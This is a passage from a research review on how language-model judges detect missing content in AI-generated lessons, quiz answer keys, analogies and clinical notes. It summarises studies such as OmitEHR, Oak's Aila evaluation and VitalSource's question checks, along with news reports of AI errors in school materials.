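Like the simple judges, both methods fail when the deleted fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on sound notes. In about 90% of such cases, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the deleted one.

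Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but didn't test this. For a lesson on primes, the list could include the section where each item belongs. The judge would then check whether the definition itself contains "greater than 1", and a mention in the closing summary wouldn't count.

The flagging rules also failed to transfer to notes from commercial products. The researchers ran both methods on 87 real notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission and 174 that the panel had cleared. The single prompt detected 85.1% of the omissions but flagged 44.2% of the cleared notes, while the pipeline detected 51.7% of the omissions and flagged 22.4% of the cleared notes. In the publisher's example, the single prompt would find 255 of the 300 omissions and raise 309 false alarms.

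Real notes are less complete than the experimental ones, which the researchers had repaired before deleting anything. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the experiment. Some of the false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the panel missed.

After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using the real notes, it detected 32.2% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. An ordinary judge, whose threshold they didn't change, detected 29.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. They didn't reset the pipeline's rule, so it has no usable result on real notes. But when the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it correctly identified the missing fact in 34 of 45 cases, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. A publisher that adopts either method would need to set the threshold on its own material, using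 lessons that experts have confirmed are complete.

### An analogy checker for lecturers

A few educational tools already use a similar method. *ANVIL* (Noviello, Birillo and Migut, 2026) describes a system that writes analogies for computer science topics and turns them into animations. For example, it compares one way of organising software to a restaurant where a waiter carries orders to the kitchen.

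GPT-4o wrote the analogies from a definition of each concept. GPT-5.2 judged them by listing the properties in the definition and marking each one from 1 (missing from the analogy) to 4 (comprehensively covered). It also rated how well each property matched something in the familiar scene. Noviello and colleagues averaged the marks over all properties and three runs, then rounded the result.

Eleven computer science educators rated the analogies for nine topics. Because the educators liked nearly all of the analogies, the researchers added three deliberately bad ones to test whether the judge could tell good from bad. The judge's coverage scores agreed moderately with the educators' median ratings (alpha = 0.66), and perfectly when the researchers reduced the scale to adequate or inadequate.

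Perfect agreement on so few analogies is weak evidence that a judge can notice omissions. The bad analogies were plausible but incorrect, so a judge could have rejected them for their errors without noticing anything missing. The educators also agreed poorly with one another on the four-point scale (an alpha of 0.15 or less), which makes their median an unreliable standard.

Averaging creates the same problem as in the clinical notes. If an analogy covers four properties fully and omits a fifth, its marks are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The average is 3.4, which rounds to 3, or "adequately stated", so the final score doesn't show the omission the judge found. Showing lecturers the mark for each property would avoid this.

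The list also contains only properties of the concept, so the judge wouldn't ask whether the analogy comes with a warning about its limits.

### When models report omissions more often than misunderstandings

One grading study seems to contradict the finding that models overlook missing content. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed the comments that a teacher and three models each wrote on the same 3,041 student answers to 50 computer science questions at a Spanish university. The table shows how many comments mentioned each kind of fault.

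| Who wrote the comment | Missing content | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 77.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-flash | 60.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.1% | 6.0% |

The models mentioned missing content about as often as the teacher did, but misconceptions less than half as often. On the weakest answers, which the teacher scored 0 to 2 out of 10, the teacher mentioned misconceptions in 31.5% of comments, while the models did so in 5% to 7%.

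The material the models received may explain much of this. Each model had the teacher's ideal answer and was told to score how well the student had covered the key concepts. It could find a gap by comparing two short texts, as GPT-5.5 did when it scored dictionary entries against a list of senses. The models had no similar reference for which misconceptions to expect. But the study didn't test the models without the ideal answer, so it can't show how much difference that answer made.

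The way the researchers counted comments may be another reason. They searched for words such as "lack" and "missing" to find comments about missing content, and for "incorrect" and words beginning with "confus" to find comments about misconceptions. A comment that an answer "lacks detail" would count as noticing missing content, even if it fitted almost any answer. The models were also much more positive in tone than the teacher and made far more suggestions for improvement, so they may have presented some misconceptions as suggestions, which the search would have missed.

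The figures therefore show what the models tended to mention. They aren't detection rates, because nobody checked whether the content a model called missing was absent. Researchers could settle both questions by deleting a required point from good answers, then having models grade them with and without the ideal answer.

A separate score for coverage doesn't isolate omissions. The models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. A teacher who saw a low coverage score couldn't tell whether the answer lacked something or was poor overall. Asking the model whether the answer covers each required point would be more informative.

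### Where the list comes from

Every version of enumerate-then-check depends on its list, because the judge won't ask about an item that isn't there.

A list of required facts is easiest to make from a source text. Models given consultation transcripts found nearly all the facts that people had listed for the same consultations. The main risk is including too much. The models' lists averaged 42 required facts, compared with 24 in the lists people wrote, and Fox and colleagues had to sort out which ones a note needed. A textbook chapter would present the same problem, since most of its sentences don't belong in a definition.

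A curriculum helps determine what suits a particular class, but it is often too general to serve as the list of points to check. An objective such as "recognise prime numbers" omits the condition "greater than 1", so someone still has to turn it into specific points.

Experts can write those points, but their lists also omit some. In 7 of 30 consultations, the models' lists contained a total of 13 important facts that the human authors had missed. Most were warnings about when to seek further help, or symptoms the patient had said they did not have.

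When there is no source, the riskiest option is to have the model that wrote the content also produce the list. If the model left a condition out of a definition, it may leave it off the list for the same reason, and the content will then pass every item. Asking repeatedly only partly solves this, as the experiment with ten combined lists showed.

A model that leaves "greater than 1" out of a definition of a prime for ten-year-olds might still include it when asked to list every condition a prime must meet. If the model writes this list without seeing the definition, the definition's wording at least can't mislead it. A list from a different model may help further, though it could have some of the same gaps.

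### Learning the list from past work

Another approach is to train a model on what experts have included before. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) did this for summaries of hospital stays. They took 5,000 stays that clinicians had already summarised and used GPT-5-mini to label which of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' records were reflected in the summaries. They then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences in a new record a clinician would include.

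To check an AI-written summary, the system uses the clinicians' past work to pick the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it. A language model then looks for each sentence in the summary, and the system reports any the model doesn't find. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the summaries and looked for the sentences, so the search was self-validation.

Lin and colleagues compared this with a version in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions from each version for 25 summaries, without knowing which version had flagged each one.

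| | Learned from past summaries | Importance judged by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The learned version was also five to seven times cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary, depending on the language model. Its advantage in finding omissions was largest when counting only those that both clinicians confirmed. This is good evidence that past expert work can be a better guide to what matters than a model's own judgement.

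The study doesn't show what share of all omissions the system finds, because nobody searched the full records for any it missed. The top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labeled as belonging in a summary, though many of the rest may have repeated the same information. The clinicians also saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, so the study can't show how readily they would confirm a false report.

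A similar system for schools could learn from textbooks, or from lessons that experienced teachers wrote from the same sources. It would also learn any bad habits in them. If most of those texts defined a prime as "divisible only by 1 and itself", the system would learn that "greater than 1" usually isn't worth including, and would rank it low for the definitions that need it.

### Dividing the work with people

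These results suggest having people decide which points a text must cover and having models do the repetitive checking. An expert could approve a list of required points for each topic. A model would check every text against the list, and a reviewer would look at the points it reported as missing.

Preparing the list is expensive, but one list can serve many texts. Extraction and auditing made up about 90% of the pipeline's cost, and the cost per note fell from 45 to 14 cents when several notes shared a list. A publisher with definitions of "prime number" for five age groups could use one list for all of them, changing only a few grades.

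Models are less reliable at deciding how serious an omission is. A physician on the research team re-graded ten missing facts that the pipeline had rated critical, and at first agreed with only one rating. After reviewing the context, the physician agreed with six, and considered all ten facts medically relevant. A teacher would also need to decide whether a missing point makes a definition wrong or merely less helpful.

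The expert should ideally write a list before seeing the model's. An expert who only reads the model's list may overlook what it lacks, for the same reasons that people overlook gaps in a lesson. In the clinical study, people and models each recorded facts that the other missed, so a combined list would have been more complete than either.

Reviewers also need to read some of the texts that pass. In the publisher's example, a random sample of 50 from the 846 definitions that the single prompt passed would contain about 11 with an omission. By checking that sample against the list, reviewers could estimate how many omissions were still going undetected.

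## Model checking in working education systems

Unlike researchers who plant errors, an organisation that supplies lessons to schools doesn't know how many errors there are to find. It has to judge its checks in other ways, such as comparing their results with teachers' ratings or students' complaints.

### Oak's judge for lesson plans

Oak National Academy offers UK teachers a free lesson-planning assistant called Aila, which draws on Oak's existing lessons and lets the teacher edit each part of the plan. *Auto-Evaluation* describes how Oak used GPT-4o to judge Aila's lessons on 24 criteria, 19 of them scored from 1 to 5 and five answered true or false. The criteria include whether quiz answers are factual and whether the lesson contradicts itself, suits the pupils' age, or shows cultural or gender bias. Oak used the scores to compare versions of Aila and find its weak points, and left the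 final decision on each lesson to the teacher. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the lessons, so it's unclear whether this was self-validation.

Several criteria concern missing content, such as whether the final quiz tests the key learning points. But the judge compares one part of the lesson plan with another. Its published list of inputs includes no curriculum document or expert lesson, so it may not detect a point that the whole plan leaves out.

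Oak published a comparison of GPT-4o with teachers on one criterion, whether the wrong options in a quiz are close enough to the right answer to be challenging. This criterion had consistently scored below average. Nineteen Oak teachers rated 311 questions in their own subjects, with one teacher per question. GPT-4o was much stricter than the teachers. One question asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The answer was a constitutional monarchy, and the other options were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. The teacher gave the options a 4, but GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.5 over ten attempts, on the grounds that the political systems were fundamentally different.

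Oak then studied the teachers' reasons and rewrote the prompt to explain, with examples, what makes a wrong option good. The weighted kappa in the table is a version of kappa that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

| | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Average squared difference from the teacher | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
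| Lower score than the teacher | 75% | 62% |
| Higher score than the teacher | 6% | 11% |

The new prompt improved agreement, but agreement was still weak and may be even weaker on new questions, because Oak measured the improvement on the same 311 questions whose ratings had guided the revision. When Fox and colleagues tuned prompts for clinical notes, most or all of the gain disappeared on consultations they had not used for tuning.

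Oak considers a strict judge better than a lenient one because it is more likely to flag a problem. Whether it is better depends on how much time people have to read the flags. With the revised prompt, GPT-4o gave a 1 to 78% of the questions that a teacher had given a 1. But the teacher had given a 1 to only 22% of the questions that GPT-4o gave a 1, up slightly from 19% before the revision.

These figures date from November 2024, when Oak was still extending the method to its safety criteria. It also planned to add a second AI agent that would use the judge's feedback to improve lessons before teachers saw them.

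### Practice questions without human review

VitalSource, an American e-textbook company, tried human review of its automatically generated practice questions but stopped. Between 2022 and 2024, it added more than 2.5 million of these questions to over 9,000 textbooks. Most are sentences from the book with a word blanked out. The generator did not use a large language model, so a model that checks these questions is checking another system's output.

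Dittel, Clark and colleagues describe VitalSource's human review in *Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions*. Members of the development team looked for common faults that they could spot without subject knowledge, since they were not experts in most of the subjects. To save time, they read the questions in spreadsheets, without the surrounding textbook. VitalSource stopped the review when it could no longer keep up with the number of questions.

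A separate analysis of student data suggests that the review achieved little. In a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others, passing the review had no statistically significant effect on whether students rated a question unhelpful. If the reviewers had removed many of the questions that students dislike, those that passed should have drawn fewer complaints than the rest.

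The regression is poor evidence against human review in general, because it covers only quick checks by people who lacked the subject knowledge and the context. Its non-significant result also doesn't prove that the effect was zero. And students' ratings measure something other than accuracy. Several students disliked an accurate question whose answer was hydrogen "peroxide", because the sentence was only an illustration and not a fact worth remembering. Students also have little reason to complain about a question that teaches an incomplete definition.

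VitalSource relies instead on a program that monitors students' answers and ratings. It withdraws a question if the average score is probably too low, or if more than one of the first 100 students gives it a thumbs down. This works at any scale, but some students have to see each bad question before it is withdrawn.

Dittel and colleagues proposed catching bad questions earlier by having GPT-4 answer each one and treating a wrong answer as a warning. They tested this on 54 chemistry questions, all of which had passed human review. Student data would have led the program to withdraw 27 of them, though often because of low scores, which may mean only that a question was hard. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 54 incorrectly. The published percentages imply that these included 8 of the 27 questions due for withdrawal (a detection rate of 30%) and 3 of the other 27 (a false-alarm rate of 11%). With numbers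 this small, the difference could be due to chance. When GPT-4 also saw each question's source paragraph, it answered more questions correctly and so caught only 6 of the 27.

One of the questions it caught had an incomplete answer key. Students had to complete the phrase "One particularly characteristic ______ of waves", and the key accepted only "phenomenon". GPT-4 answered "property", which fits equally well, so a student who gave that answer would have been marked wrong. GPT-4 supplied the missing entry by answering the question, without being asked whether the key was complete. This avoids the difficulty models have in finding gaps in a finished list. But a single answer can reveal at most one missing entry, and the gap would have gone unnoticed if GPT-4 had answered "phenomenon".

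### Omissions in 43,227 English questions

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in answer keys, also analysed a much larger collection of questions from a system they ran themselves. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* describes how ten language models wrote questions for American English lessons in February and March 2026. The 43,227 questions that received a score cover 755 curriculum standards from grade 1 to grade 12. They include multiple-choice questions with one or several right answers and fill-in-the-blank questions, for which the model had to list every acceptable answer. The researchers have published no data from students or ratings by human experts.

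Most questions went through two checks. In the first, called self-validation, the model that had written the question was told in the same conversation to act as a hostile reviewer and correct its draft. For a fill-in question, it had to try each answer in the blank, delete any that didn't fit, then think of three to five words an expert might write and add the ones that worked. In the second check, a commercial model that was not one of the ten that wrote questions scored the question on more than 100 criteria. A question passed if it scored above 0.85 out of 1.

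In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions and 97.8% passed. The pass rate was 99.1% for multiple-choice questions and 96.5% for fill-in questions.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues report that 2,586 fill-in questions failed across all the runs. The commercial judge attributed 316 of these failures to an answer missing from the key and 33 to an answer that didn't belong there. This suggests that missing answers can remain common even after a review with explicit instructions to look for them.

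The ratio is easy to misread because only about 13% of the failures were errors in the answer key. For roughly 36%, the complaint was that the difficulty didn't match the label, usually because students could guess the missing word from a familiar phrase.

The ratio also depends on a model judge whose fail verdicts are unstable. When the judge scored the same questions again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on fill-in questions, compared with 96% of its passes. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as an indication of direction, not a measured rate. The true ratio could be higher, since model judges tend to overlook omissions, or lower, since they tend to propose additions to answer keys that are already complete.

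In a small manual audit, the researchers read every failed grade 12 fill-in question from successive versions of the system, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the writer. They first found 8 answer keys that included a wrong answer and 2 that left out a correct one. After they added rules telling the model to be more precise, they found 3 that included a wrong answer and 4 that left out a correct one. Each version had only 10 to 12 failures, and the audit covered only questions that the commercial judge had already failed. Still, neither ratio is close to 10 to 1, and the change suggests that the balance depends partly on the instructions. A publisher who tells a model to accept only exact answers may get fewer wrong entries in the keys but more missing ones.

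Chen and colleagues also gave 300 questions from the final run, 100 of each type, to three other model judges. They withheld the original verdicts from these judges and gave them a different set of criteria.

| Judge | Accepted, one right answer | Accepted, several right answers | Accepted, fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial judge | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 95% | 87% |
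| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 99% |

All four judges accepted fill-in questions least often, so the weakness of that format isn't specific to the commercial judge. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 fill-in questions that the commercial judge had passed, citing an incomplete answer key as the main fault in 12 of them. Gemini cited the same main fault in 18 of its 31 rejections.

However, in the answer-key experiment GPT-5.1 often proposed additions to lists that were already complete, so some of these complaints are probably false alarms. The judges also disagreed with one another. At the failure rate of the final run, the other judges' agreement with the commercial judge had a kappa of only about 0.13. The 97.8% pass rate therefore shows that the system learned to satisfy one judge, whose feedback it used throughout to improve its prompts. The share of questions that a teacher would accept is unknown.

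The researchers then tried to train a cheaper judge, Qwen2.5 14B, on about 40,000 of the commercial judge's verdicts. The first version agreed with the commercial judge on 93.4% of new questions, but approving every question would have produced 93.3% agreement, and it caught only 8% of the questions that the commercial judge had failed. A later version caught 63%, but only 15% of its flags were correct. In a batch of 1,000 questions with 67 failures, the later version would find about 42 of them and wrongly flag more than 230 other questions.

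Chen and colleagues recommend judging each student's answer against a rubric rather than a complete answer key where possible. A model would then only have to judge whether "property" fits the sentence about waves, without having to list the word in advance. They haven't tested this with students, and it would move the risk of error from quiz preparation to marking.

### Errors that reached families

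Two local news stories from 2026 about a school planner show how errors can reach students when nobody checks material carefully. In August, a parent at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, found bizarre errors in the students' planner, according to Schanie's *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky*, a report for the television station WDRB. The planner's map called the state "Venecky", and Gizmodo adds that its list of planets included an extra one named "Marc". The school had designed the planner itself, according to records described in Schanie's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*. The school district called it an isolated incident and said it showed the importance of reviewing materials before handing them out.

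In September, a parent in Houston found many errors in classwork made with AI. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026), a local radio station's summary of an earlier report, mentions a map with misspelled or invented places and a story whose characters' names changed.

Neither city's coverage mentions a check by a model, so these cases are not evidence that such checks fail. A model might well have noticed the changing names, since models are fairly good at finding contradictions within a text. An education author interviewed by KTRH recommended asking the AI to audit its own work two or three times. That could help catch such inconsistencies but is much less likely to reveal a missing step or exception. News stories are a poor guide to which faults are common, because a parent can photograph "Venecky" but cannot easily notice what a worksheet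 leaves out.

Schools that buy material can't easily find out how well it works. *Study* (Apfel, 2026), an article for the news site EdSurge, describes a brief by EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials. EdReports examined the AI features of 10 companies: four of the largest publishers, three medium-sized ones and three digital companies. Only one had third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes.

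That finding is about learning, not accuracy, so the other nine companies may still check their content carefully. But companies can add AI features to a product a school already uses, sometimes without telling the school. Teachers who approved the original lessons line by line may never see the explanations that a later update generates for their students.
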